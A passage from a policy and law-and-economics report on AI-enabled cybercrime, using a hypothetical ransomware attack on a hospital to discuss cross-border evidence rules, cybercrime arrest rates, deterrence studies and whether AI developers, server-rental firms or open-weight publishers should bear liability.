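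None of the eight companies mainly sells access to AI models or rents out servers, so the hospital's investigators shouldn't count on a 76% chance. Some investigators do get what they need through direct requests. One officer told Europol they had obtained copies of servers this way from countries outside the EU, and thought an MLAT request would have been useless in that case. But a court may not accept the results. Only 14 of the 27 EU member states clearly allow their authorities to collect data by voluntary cooperation, and respondents from 12 of those said courts can admit the data as evidence.

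### Records that providers have deleted

A provider keeps records for as long as its business needs them or the law requires. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive that had made telecoms companies keep data for the police, and national rules have differed since. Outside the EU, respondents reported required periods of six months in Switzerland and twelve in Serbia. Canada has no minimum, and many large providers there keep data for between 90 days and several years. A request that takes ten months will often arrive after the records have been deleted, unless someone has asked the provider to preserve them.

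The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, lets one state ask another to preserve data quickly. But only records that still exist can be preserved, and investigators may not know which company to ask until they receive the answer to an earlier request.

Longer retention would help, but it would reduce the privacy of everyone whose records a provider keeps. In April 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that states may require internet access providers to keep all customers' IP addresses to fight crime. Providers must store the addresses separately from other personal data, so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about people's private lives. The European Commission has been assessing whether to propose common retention rules. But retention laws generally apply to telecoms and internet access companies, so a new one would not necessarily cover a model's developer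 or the firm that rented out the attacker's server.

### Ways around the treaty

Governments have tried for years to avoid the MLAT process. Brazilian police arrested a Facebook executive in 2016 in a dispute over messages, and American prosecutors used a domestic warrant to demand emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft fought the warrant all the way to the Supreme Court. In 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which made clear that an American order covers data an American provider holds abroad.

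The Act also allows the United States to sign agreements under which another country's authorities can send orders directly to American companies, including orders for content. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026), negotiations with the EU have stalled because the United States wants a framework followed by separate deals with member states, while the EU wants a single agreement for all of them. A British investigator could therefore order the developer to produce the attacker's prompts, while a German one still needs the treaty. The British investigator may not use the agreement to target Americans or people in the United States, a restriction that is hard to apply when the attacker is unidentified.

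Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has also allowed German prosecutors to send a binding production order to a foreign company's representative in another member state. A company must appoint a representative in the EU if it has a significant number of users there or directs its services there. It generally has ten days to comply with an order, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to critical infrastructure. An attack that is forcing a hospital to divert ambulances might well qualify. Prosecutors can also use a preservation order to freeze data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. Member states must set the maximum fine at 2% or more of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Judge-Raza 2026, *EU e-Evidence*).

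The definition of a service provider covers many cloud and software services, so it probably includes both the developer and the server company if they do enough business in the EU. It excludes financial services, so police following a ransom payment through a bank need another way to get the bank's records. Judge-Raza warns that a valid European order doesn't necessarily make it lawful for an American company to disclose the content of communications, and the regulation has a procedure for companies to object on that ground. In the hospital case, the developer might supply the account holder's name and login addresses within ten days but refuse to supply the prompts.

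Many countries were late to prepare. In March 2026 the Commission began proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported fully adopting the accompanying directive. Portugal published its law two days after the start date and gave providers six months to appoint a representative, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026). Loupia's *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques* (2026) reports that French magistrates still could not use the new orders in late September because France had no implementing law. Authorities in other countries had begun issuing them by then, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). Eurojust's *European Judicial Cybercrime Network holds 21st plenary meeting on digital evidence* (2026) describes a meeting in late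 November at which prosecutors and judges were still discussing the change.

As of spring 2026, the computer system for sending orders and data had a 25-megabyte limit, and a copy of a rented server's disk can be thousands of times larger. Some companies told Europol and Eurojust that they might stop answering voluntary requests once the binding system started. That would hurt Denmark, which is outside the regulation and relies on voluntary disclosure.

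Two wider treaties are less advanced. The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would let investigators directly ask providers in other member countries for a subscriber's details, and domain registrars for who registered a web address. It lacks the EU's binding deadlines. The protocol needed five ratifications and had not taken effect when the SIRIUS report went to press, though Eurojust's president expected it to in August 2026. In December 2024, the UN adopted a cybercrime convention meant to help countries exchange electronic evidence. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it, but only three of the necessary 40 had ratified it (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The United States has not signed.

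### Privacy and human rights

Some of the delay in the MLAT process comes from checks that protect people. An American judge reviews Germany's request before anyone opens the account, and officials remove material that Germany doesn't need. Civil-liberties groups objected to the proposed American agreement with Britain, arguing that it would weaken users' privacy and expand government surveillance. The e-Evidence Regulation raises a similar concern, because a company may have to act on an order from a country whose courts it knows nothing about, and the user may never find out.

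Supporters can reply that the regulation moves the checks to the country that issues the order. A prosecutor can approve an order for a subscriber's name, but a judge or similar authority must approve one for content. The company can object if an order threatens press freedom or plainly breaches fundamental rights, and must preserve the data while the authorities decide. This is a reasonable answer for countries that share a charter of rights and a supreme court, but it relies a good deal on the company, which may have little reason to spend money defending a stranger's account.

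Short deadlines also make it easier for criminals to obtain private data by posing as police. Companies told Europol that they already have trouble verifying that a request comes from a real police officer, and staff with eight hours to respond may skip the check.

The objections to the UN convention are more serious, because countries that jail people for what they write could use it to ask other countries for evidence. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe proposals to extend the convention before anyone has tried it. Russia wants to cover extremism, offences involving historical content, and a catch-all category of other harmful acts committed through computers. China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. It also proposes that payment, advertising and technical-support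 firms could be liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services.

Several of the proposals address real harms such as online scams and abuse of women and children, but the EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain wants proof that existing treaties leave a gap before anyone adds offences. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention already applies whatever technology is used, so it covers hacking with an AI agent as hacking. That seems right for the hospital case, where the police have plenty of offences to charge but lack records and cooperation.

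A slow system also harms privacy. Rizer and Hobson warn that frustrated governments turn to informal channels or require companies to store data inside their borders, where local police can reach it without a foreign judge's approval. Their warning is a good argument for a faster process with safeguards, but a weak one for sharing evidence with every government that asks.

### Requests that speed cannot help

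Faster requests help most when a company in a cooperative country has a useful record that it will soon delete. In the paid-service version of the hospital case, a ten-day order could produce the attacker's login addresses while the next company in the chain still has its logs. Three such orders in a row would take about a month. This speed could make some otherwise hopeless investigations feasible, and it matters most when attackers route their activity through several countries.

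An EU deadline has no effect on a server company in a state that refuses to help, unless the company also does business in the EU. Signing a convention doesn't guarantee help either, because governments keep grounds for refusal and can leave a request unanswered. Russia prompted the negotiations for the UN convention, yet LockBit's alleged administrator is probably still in Russia.

No request can produce a record that nobody made, such as a developer's log of the attack in the open-weight version. The rental company may have kept logs without checking its customer's identity. If so, the name the police receive is false, even if it arrives in ten days instead of ten months. The SIRIUS figures don't separate cases lost to delay from cases lost to refusal or missing records, so it is hard to say how many investigations the new rules will save. Careful attackers can also choose where they rent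 their servers, and a faster EU system gives them more reason to rent elsewhere.

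## How often offenders are arrested and convicted

A failed investigation can leave no trace in court records, so it is hard to say how often the police succeed. In the best-known estimate for the United States, about 0.3% of reported cybercrimes lead to an arrest. That estimate uses 2016 figures and comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 paper by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the think tank Third Way.

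### How Third Way arrived at 0.3%

No public database covered computer-crime arrests by every American police force, so the researchers added up three sources. State and local police reported 581 arrests for hacking in 2016, and the Secret Service, which also investigates financial crime, reported 251 for cybercrime. The FBI had published no figure for that year, so the researchers assumed it made between 49 and 105 arrests, its totals for 2015 and 2014. They give the sum as 871 to 927. The correct sum is 881 to 937, which barely changes the result.

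They then divided these totals by 298,728, the number of complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received in 2016. The higher total gives a rate of 0.31%. They assumed that only one victim in six reports the crime, which puts the rate for all offences closer to 0.05%.

The 0.05% figure is much less certain, because it depends on a guess about how many crimes go unreported. *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime* (Mehta, 2019) notes that the IC3 estimated that it received reports of 10 to 12% of incidents, which would make the rate 0.03 to 0.04%. In a 2018 Gallup poll, one in four households had experienced cybercrime in the past year. That implies the IC3 receives reports of roughly one incident in 90, which would lower the rate to 0.003%.

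Eoyang and colleagues contrast their estimate of 0.31% with the 2016 clearance rates for ordinary crime, which were about 18% for property crime and 46% for violent crime. Police clear a case when they arrest and charge at least one person and refer them for prosecution. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because clearance rates count solved cases while the estimate counts arrests. In December 2025, for example, Indian police working with the FBI arrested six people over a call-centre fraud with more than 600 American victims, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). If 600 victims had complained and the charges covered all of them, the police would have cleared every case, but Third Way's method would give a rate of 1%, or six arrests for 600 complaints.

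The arrests and the complaints also cover different crimes. The local arrests were for breaking into computers, but by the researchers' count, at least a third of the complaints did not involve even an attempted breach. Police may have recorded some arrests for online fraud simply as fraud, which would leave them out of the total. And the local figure came from only 6,849 of the country's roughly 18,000 agencies.

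A rough correction raises the published rate of 0.3% about twentyfold, to about 6%. It assumes that the true number of local arrests in 2016 was three times the number reported, because even in 2019 the agencies that used the reporting system served less than a third of the population. It also counts only the 33,029 complaints that look most like hacking, which concerned personal data breaches, ransomware and other malware. Both adjustments are generous, since the Secret Service's arrests probably include other kinds of crime, and 6% is still only a third of the clearance rate for property crime. The exact figure of 0.3% deserves little weight, but arrests do seem to be rare.

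### The risk to one offender

The hospital's attacker presumably cares less about the arrest rate per incident than about the chance of ever being arrested. That chance is higher for someone who attacks hundreds of victims, because each attack risks arrest.

Suppose each reported incident carries a 0.3% chance of arrest, independent of the others. The chance of avoiding arrest over 200 reported incidents is then 0.997^200, or about 55%, which leaves a 45% chance of at least one arrest. After 1,000 reported incidents, the chance of at least one arrest is 95%. The calculation counts only reported incidents. If only one victim in six goes to the police, 200 attacks produce about 33 reports, and the chance of an arrest is about 10%.

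The assumption that each incident carries an independent risk of arrest is doubtful. Offenders in a state that refuses to extradite anyone have almost no chance of arrest, however many attacks they commit. Suppose half of all offenders have this protection and the other half face a 0.6% risk per reported incident. The average risk is still 0.3%, but after 200 incidents each, police would have arrested about 70% of the exposed half and none of the protected half, which is 35% overall. Skill has a similar effect, because careful attackers tend to be careful every time.

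Repeated attacks can also make an arrest more likely than in the simple calculation. Each attack may give investigators another clue, like the nickname CrowdStrike's analyst found in several breaches. Having many victims also gives the police a better reason to take the case. The FBI says complaints linking the Indian call centre to $48.7 million in losses encouraged investigators in India to pursue it.

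The distinction between incidents and offenders matters especially for AI-enabled crime. If an AI agent lets each offender attack ten times as many targets, and police arrest the same number of people as before, the arrest rate per incident falls by 90% even though each offender is just as likely to be arrested. A falling rate would therefore be weak evidence that AI helps criminals escape. The harm would still be greater, because there would be ten times as many victims.

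### Newer figures from the United States

The IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Complaints were up from 859,532 in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, and were more than three times the 2016 total. Police would have needed to make about 3,100 arrests in 2025 to keep Third Way's rate at 0.31%. It is hard to check whether they did, because Mehta found that the FBI stopped publishing cybercrime arrests by field office after 2015 and that most of the other federal agencies involved gave no figures.

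The FBI does report arrests from particular operations. In 2025 it took part in 13 joint operations against fraudulent call centres in India, which led to about 175 arrests. People filed more than 80,000 complaints that year about the two kinds of fraud the FBI associates with such centres, so the number of arrests was about 0.2% of the number of complaints. This figure excludes arrests in other countries, and some of the 175 arrests probably concerned earlier offences.

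The IC3 classified 22,364 of the 2025 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. This count may miss many cases because victims can't always tell that a caller's voice was cloned or that a model wrote an email. Nobody can calculate an enforcement gap for AI-enabled crime because there is no matching count of arrests.

If the hospital filed a complaint, it would join 3,611 others that reported ransomware in 2025. Their combined losses were $32 million, but the FBI says this figure normally excludes lost business, staff time and outside repair work, which make up almost all of the hospital's $3 million loss.

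Victims can sometimes recover money without an arrest. In 3,900 cases in 2025, an IC3 team asked banks to freeze stolen funds, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. A bank can freeze funds without knowing who stole them, but it has to act before the money is moved again. Freezing funds does little for a hospital whose main loss is cancelled operations.

The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) explains why cybercrime statistics have been slow to improve. At least 13 federal agencies collect information on cybercrime, but they have no common definition of it and no way to combine their results. It also isn't always clear what to count. A breach at one company can affect millions of people, and a statistician could reasonably record one victim or millions.

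The national police database lets officers note that a suspect used computer equipment, but the only examples in the current manual concern drivers distracted by their phones. The National Academies panel also found that officers had listed "cyberspace" as the location of some rapes and physical assaults, which the database's rules don't allow. About a third of agencies, including the New York and Los Angeles police, did not submit data in the required format in 2021 and 2022. The panel proposes a short list of cybercrime categories that police could attach to any recorded offence, but it doubts that any single source will ever produce an exact count.

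### Figures from England and Wales

The Cyber Helpline, a British charity for victims, estimates that cybercrime affects more than five million people a year in England and Wales and that about 1.7 million of them report it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Justice System Failing Cybercrime Victims, Cyber Helpline Finds*, only one in 1,000 cases of fraud or computer misuse (hacking and related offences) leads to a charge. It is unclear whether this figure covers all cases or only reported ones, which could make a threefold difference.

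Other online offences lead to charges or convictions somewhat more often. Six in 1,000 stalking and harassment cases end in a conviction, and 12 in 1,000 intimate abuse cases lead to a charge or a court summons. Victims of these offences are probably more likely to know the offender, so the police can skip much of the tracing.

The charity also cites a government finding that less than 1% of police resources go to cybercrime, although it accounts for about 40% of all crime. If so, the charging rate is low partly because the police devote so few resources to it, and the rate understates what they could achieve. That weakens the argument that turning to third parties is the only option left, though a government would still have to find the money and trained officers.

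### Arrests, charges and convictions

The British figures mix charges with convictions, and the American estimate uses arrests. A case can stop at any of these stages. Police may release a suspect they have arrested, prosecutors may drop a charge, and a court may acquit.

If victims report 10,000 of 60,000 offences, the police would make 31 arrests at Third Way's rate. If prosecutors then put 20 of those people on trial and courts convict 18, a minister could truthfully cite a 90% conviction rate, even though only 0.03% of the offences ended in a conviction. Prosecutors can raise the conviction rate by taking only their strongest cases to court, but that doesn't help the victims of the other 59,982 offences.

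Conviction figures are scarce. Eoyang and colleagues found that the FBI secured nine convictions for internet fraud in 2016 from cases it developed with IC3 data, down from nineteen the year before. That is about one conviction for every 33,000 complaints, but the count excludes convictions in cases that began some other way.

A convicted offender may still be unable to pay what a court orders. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, describes the sentences of three men in their early twenties who wrote and used Mirai, a program that hijacks internet-connected devices and uses them to attack websites. A court sentenced one of them to community service and six months' home confinement, and ordered him to pay $8.6 million for attacks on Rutgers University.

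### Whether enforcement deters

A low arrest rate might still deter crime if offenders fear arrest enough, and economists have long asked whether harsher penalties can make up for being rarely imposed. The best evidence on deterrence concerns denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Researchers can count many of these attacks automatically, without relying on victims' reports.

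*Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) used a sample of attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008, and found that enforcing the Budapest Convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. It found no similar effect in countries that enforced the convention with a reservation about international cooperation. This contrast helps separate the convention's effect from that of other policing improvements a country may be making when it joins, since those could have reduced attacks in both groups. If cooperation made the difference, the slow treaty requests that delay many investigations may also weaken deterrence.

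Some of the attacks seem to have moved to countries that had not signed, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017). The worldwide reduction was therefore presumably smaller than 11.8%. The data are also nearly twenty years old.

More recent studies look at booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks to customers with little technical skill, often for $10 to $20 a month. Collier and colleagues modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. They used the long-term trend and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect, then measured how far the actual number fell short around the time of a police action. Their main data came from decoy machines that attackers tried to use as relays. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to a larger police campaign that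 began in December 2022, using four separate sets of attack counts.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% fewer | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% fewer | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI seizes 15 web domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% fewer | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
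| The FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | 20 to 40% fewer | About 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
| Authorities seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | No significant change | None | Vu and colleagues |

The seizures of December 2022 took down about half of all active booters. More than half of the seized sites returned at new web addresses, typically within a day. They attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits, yet the total number of attacks recovered. The two biggest booters had survived, and new, smaller ones replaced those that closed. Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat the estimated reduction in attacks as an upper limit on the effect of the seizures. All the sites seized in May 2023 came back.

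Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell below the level their model predicted, then matched those periods to known events, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect. But *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the December 2018 seizures using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found a temporary reduction. The differences between countries are also consistent with the seizures having an effect. Attacks on American targets fell by 49%, but attacks on French targets did not change significantly, possibly because many French customers use French-language services that the FBI had not touched.

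Court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. Attacks fell after the sentencing of people connected with Mirai and with a booter called vDOS, but other well-publicised sentences had no visible effect. Enforcement can also provoke retaliation. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

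One of the cheapest measures involved no arrests. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, this cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets continued to rise, which makes the United States a rough control group. Growth in Britain resumed in August, about two months after the adverts ended. Many booter customers wrongly believe that the service is legal, and the police think most of them are minors, so they probably learned something from the adverts that the hospital's attacker would already know.

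The longer campaign may have had a cumulative effect that the attack counts don't show. Almost half of the booters seized in the first wave never returned, and two operators openly gave up and offered their domains and code for sale. Vu and colleagues also found more fear of arrest in forum discussions than in similar discussions five years earlier, although the number of posts was small.

Booters are fairly easy to target because customers have to be able to find their websites. Criminals who resell access to AI models have the same weakness, so seizing their sites might reduce misuse for a few weeks at a time. This could help in the paid-service version of the hospital case if the attacker depended on a reseller. In the open-weight version, the attacker already has a copy of the model and could keep using it if the download site disappeared.

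## The economic argument for making third parties pay

An obvious answer to a low arrest rate is a harsher penalty. In 1968, Gary Becker published the standard model of how harsh it needs to be, which Huang (2023) summarises in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*. A rational offender compares the gain from a crime with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance p of receiving it. To make the expected penalty equal the harm H, a government has to set the penalty at H/p.

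The hospital lost $3 million. For the expected penalty to equal that loss at Third Way's arrest rate of 0.3%, the penalty would have to be $3 million divided by 0.003, or $1 billion. At 6%, the rate after generous corrections, it would be $50 million. A smaller penalty might deter the attacker, who cares about the ransom and not the hospital's loss. But at the lower arrest rate, deterring someone who hoped for only $300,000 would still take a penalty of $100 million.

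Few attackers have that much money. If this one owns $500,000, a fine can take no more than that, and the expected loss is 0.3% of it, or $1,500. In purely financial terms, any attack likely to bring in more than $1,500 is worth attempting. A repeat offender runs a higher risk of eventual arrest, but one more attack adds very little to that risk.

Huang notes that in Becker's model, a government trying to save money should spend less on catching people and set fines as high as possible, because fines cost almost nothing to impose. That stops working once the fine exceeds what offenders own. Prison can substitute for the part they cannot pay, but only if the police catch them. If the chance of being caught is 0.3%, the expected punishment from a ten-year sentence is eleven days in prison, and from a thirty-year sentence about a month.

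Governments can't lengthen prison sentences indefinitely, as Lichtman and Posner (2004) explain in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*. Prison is expensive, and juries hesitate to impose very long terms for non-violent crimes. An attacker who already faces the maximum also has no reason to limit the damage. If encrypting one ward's records carried a life sentence, encrypting the whole hospital's would add no further punishment.

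### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how people behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 who causes a $100,000 accident loses $30,000, the same as if the accident had caused $30,000 of harm. People in this position engage in risky activities too often and have too little reason to be careful.

Suppose someone spends x on care, the probability of an accident is then q(x), and an accident would cause a loss of L. The best level of care for society minimises x + q(x)L. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral person whose total assets y are less than L will instead minimise x + q(x)y. Because they can lose only y, reducing the risk is worth less to them than to society, so they spend less on care, and nothing at all if y is small enough.

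Suppose a $2,700 precaution reduces the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 2%. It prevents an expected loss of $8,000, so it is worth buying. But under strict liability, a person with $30,000 saves only 8% of $30,000, or $2,400, and won't buy it. Under negligence, a careful person owes nothing even if an accident happens, so the precaution saves the full 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, and the person will buy it. Shavell shows more generally that negligence can keep some people careful whose assets are too small for strict liability to do so, though very poor people are careless under either rule.

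Shavell was writing about accidents, such as one at a nuclear plant whose owner has $100 million but could cause billions in losses. The hospital's attacker meant to cause harm, so Shavell's results about care don't apply, though the attacker will still attack too often. Those results are more relevant to third parties, because a small computer-rental firm or a three-person laboratory might also be unable to pay $3 million.

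Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, complain that scholars have used the same terms for defendants who can't pay and defendants who aren't caught. The two problems need different remedies. If courts reach a rich offender only one time in ten, they can award ten times the harm, but a larger award doesn't deter an offender with no money. The hospital's attacker presents both problems, and each makes the other worse. When arrest is unlikely, the necessary penalty is so large that almost nobody could pay it.

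### Control and activity level

Lichtman and Posner considered whether internet service providers (ISPs), the companies that connect customers to the internet, should be liable for worms and viruses that other people create and spread through their networks. They opposed complete immunity for ISPs but did not choose between negligence and strict liability.

In the economic argument, the liability rule hardly matters when a delivery driver is easy to identify and can afford to pay for accidents, because the driver and the employer can divide the risk in the employment contract. But if witnesses see the company's name on the van but not the driver, or the driver has no money, much of the loss falls on the victim. The driver and employer will then together take too little care unless the law makes the employer liable. The hospital is in that victim's position. The attacker may have accepted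 the developer's terms of service, but an anonymous criminal's promise to cover the damage is worthless, and the hospital has no contract with the developer.

Lichtman and Posner give two reasons for holding a particular third party liable: control and activity level. A third party has control if it is well placed to detect or deter the harmful act. An employer can screen its drivers, and an ISP can notice when a home computer starts sending identical attachments, much as a bank notices unusual spending on a stolen card. In the paid-service version of the hospital case, the developer has more information than an ISP would because it receives the attacker's instructions.

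A third party can exercise control without policing everyone. In an article for the Cato Institute, Lichtman suggests that the law could require ISPs to send warnings to customers accused of copyright infringement. A copyright holder sees only an internet address, but the ISP can match it to a name and billing address.

Even if a third party can't do more to prevent harm, liability can reduce harm by lowering its activity level. A firm that has to pay for the accidents its service causes will charge more, and customers will use the service less. Lichtman and Posner doubt that this reason alone justifies holding ISPs liable, because a new subscriber also benefits online shops, friends and others who don't pay the ISP. They find it more persuasive when competing products differ in risk. The argument could apply to two equally useful AI models if one is much easier to use in an attack on a hospital.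 Liability would make that model more expensive and move some customers to the other.

Neither reason settles whether a third party should pay. A telephone company could detect crank calls by monitoring everyone's calls, but Lichtman and Posner think this would be a bad idea because it would invade privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls.

Lichtman and Posner are also suspicious of firms that give up control and then claim to have none. Their examples include a taxi company that sets up each cab as a separate corporation, and Grokster, a music-sharing service whose designers arguably made it unable to monitor for copyright infringement. A publisher of open weights also gives up control by choice, but it may have reasons other than avoiding responsibility, such as letting researchers inspect the model or letting customers keep confidential data on their own machines. Lichtman and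 Posner's point is a good reason to examine the decision to publish, but a weaker reason to treat the publisher as if it could still close the attacker's account.

### Kraakman's conditions applied to three firms

A gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent misconduct by refusing its service or cooperation. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold such parties liable for failing to prevent misconduct. Kraakman regards punishing wrongdoers directly as the normal strategy, so one condition for gatekeeper liability is that direct punishment is inadequate. The other three, in Huang's summary, are that the gatekeeper can stop the misconduct, can do so more cheaply than the police, and has some incentive of its own to try.

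| Condition | Developer running its own service | Computer-rental firm | Publisher of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct punishment falls short | Yes, though account records may help the police | Yes, though rental records may help the police | Yes, and the publisher may have no useful records |
| The firm can stop the attack | Often, by refusing instructions or closing the account | Sometimes, by checking identities or switching off a machine, but it may not know what the machine is doing | Only before release, by training the model differently or withholding it |
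| It can do so more cheaply than the police | Probably, if its filters rarely block honest users | Yes for identity checks, probably not for inspecting customers' work | Doubtful, because withholding a model also denies it to honest users |
| It has its own incentive | Some, from its reputation and the cost of stolen keys | Some, from unpaid bills when customers use stolen cards | Little beyond its reputation |

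The argument for making third parties pay is strongest for the developer running its own service and weakest for the publisher. The rental firm could reasonably be responsible for knowing who its customers are, but not for understanding everything they run.

Huang reasons that willing gatekeepers need less supervision, but the incentive condition is a little awkward because a gatekeeper with a strong enough incentive would stop attacks without liability. The best candidate for liability is presumably a firm that has some incentive to stop attacks, but a weaker one than the victims would like.

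That probably describes the developer. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) distinguishes harm to a platform's users from harm to "involuntary bystanders". Users who feel unsafe may leave, so a platform has a commercial reason to protect them if they understand the risk. Bystanders have no such influence, and Spier and Van Loo think the case for liability is strongest when bystanders are the victims. The hospital is a bystander in both versions of the case. It may never have been the developer's customer, and it could not have prevented the attack by cancelling a subscription.

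A gatekeeper may prevent less harm than it appears to, because the people it turns away can go elsewhere. Huang describes how a bank that checks its customers more strictly can drive money launderers to other banks. Those banks then tighten their own checks, and the industry may spend too much. An attacker turned away by one AI developer can likewise try another or download an open-weight model. If a developer blocks 100 attacks and 80 of them succeed with another model, it has prevented only 20.

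*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which concerns corporate wrongdoing, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if it works alongside direct liability to deter wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives, which depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. For AI-enabled crime, one alternative is to give the police more money.

### A filter that costs more than it saves

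Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a filter that refuses suspicious requests. The filter prevents $4 million of harm but also blocks legitimate work worth $5 million, such as security tests that hospitals have ordered on their own networks. The developer loses only $1 million in revenue from that work, and its customers and the people they serve lose the other $4 million.

| | Society | Developer without liability | Developer with full liability |
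|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | +$4 million | $0 | +$4 million in damages avoided |
| Cost of the filter | −$2 million | −$2 million | −$2 million |
| Legitimate work blocked | −$5 million | −$1 million | −$1 million |
| Result | −$3 million | −$3 million | +$1 million |

Without liability, the developer rightly leaves the filter out. With full liability, it installs the filter and gains $1 million, while society as a whole loses $3 million.

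A more accurate filter reverses the conclusion. If it blocked only $1.5 million of legitimate work, of which the developer lost $300,000, society would gain $500,000. The developer would install it only if it were liable, because otherwise the filter would cost it $2.3 million and save it nothing. In this example, the filter is worth having if it blocks less than $2 million of legitimate work, so the argument depends heavily on how often filters stop honest users and how much that costs them.

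Perry and Zarsky (2015), in *Who Should Be Liable for Online Anonymous Defamation?*, describe a similar bias in decisions about single comments. If a website can be liable for what its users write, it may be sued for leaving up a defamatory comment but loses almost nothing by removing an honest one, so it removes comments when in doubt. A developer's staff would have the same reason to refuse a doubtful request.

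Lichtman and Posner reply that uncaptured benefits are common and don't usually excuse anyone from taking care. A restaurant brings customers to the shops next door, but it still has to pass health inspections. They would rather subsidise the beneficial activity. In the filter example, a subsidy of $4 million for the legitimate work would solve the problem. If the developer installed the filter, it would lose the subsidy and $1 million in revenue, and pay the $2 million cost, to avoid $4 million in damages. This works in theory, but the government would have to know how much the work was worth to people who never put a price on it.

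A negligence rule could reach the same result without a subsidy. A court would compare the $4 million of harm prevented with the filter's total cost of $7 million, including the blocked work, and find that a reasonable developer would not install it. But the court would have to count losses to customers who aren't in the courtroom. The hospital will be there with a $3 million bill, so a judge or jury could easily underestimate the customers' losses.

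Spier and Van Loo propose adjusting the damages. In one of their examples, a bad actor's content causes harm of 40, gives users a benefit of 15 and brings the platform revenue of 30. The total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm, so the content is worth keeping, but a platform that has to pay 40 to earn 30 will remove it. They would subtract the users' benefit from the damages, leaving 25, so that the platform keeps the content.

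In the filter example, this rule would subtract the $4 million of benefits that the developer doesn't capture from the $4 million of harm, leaving damages of zero. The developer would make the right decision, but the victims would get nothing. Spier and Van Loo accept that the level of damages that creates the best incentives may not be the best for compensating victims. The deduction is justified only because the filter also affects honest users. Nobody but the attacker benefits from an attack on a hospital, so if the developer could have blocked the attacker's account without affecting honest users, there would be nothing to deduct.

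Spier and Van Loo suggest another way to limit excessive blocking, which is to require platforms to notify users before removing them and let them appeal. This would help a security tester whose account the developer closed by mistake, though advance notice would also give a real attacker time to finish the attack.

### Victims, honest customers and smaller rivals

Lichtman and Posner use road accidents to address the concern that liability makes victims careless. Pedestrians can prevent some accidents by being careful, but the law doesn't excuse drivers for that reason. Instead, it reduces what a careless victim can recover. If a court found the hospital 40% responsible for the attack because it had ignored a known flaw, the hospital would bear $1.2 million of its loss and the developer $1.8 million.

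Lichtman and Posner add that an ISP can require its subscribers to install security software and disconnect those who don't. A developer has no such power over a hospital that isn't its customer, so more depends on the court's reduction.

Liability can also drive away honest customers. Spier and Van Loo describe a model of gun sales, by Spier and Bruce Hay, in which criminals will pay more than hunters. If manufacturers have to cover the harm, the price goes up and more hunters than criminals stop buying. Suppose an AI service costs $20 a month per customer to run and has 99 honest customers and one attacker, who does $2,000 of damage a month. Spreading the damages over all 100 customers raises the price to $40. If 50 honest customers leave, the price has to rise to $60 because the remaining 50 customers must cover the same damages. More honest customers may leave at that price while an attacker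 expecting a large ransom stays, and in the extreme case the service closes.

The spiral occurs only if the developer cannot tell its customers apart. Lichtman and Posner argue that an ISP would charge risky users more and safe users less, so the users it drove away would be the risky ones. An AI developer could do something similar by restricting hacking tools to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. But these checks are expensive, and a small security firm may find it harder than a large one to prove its honesty.

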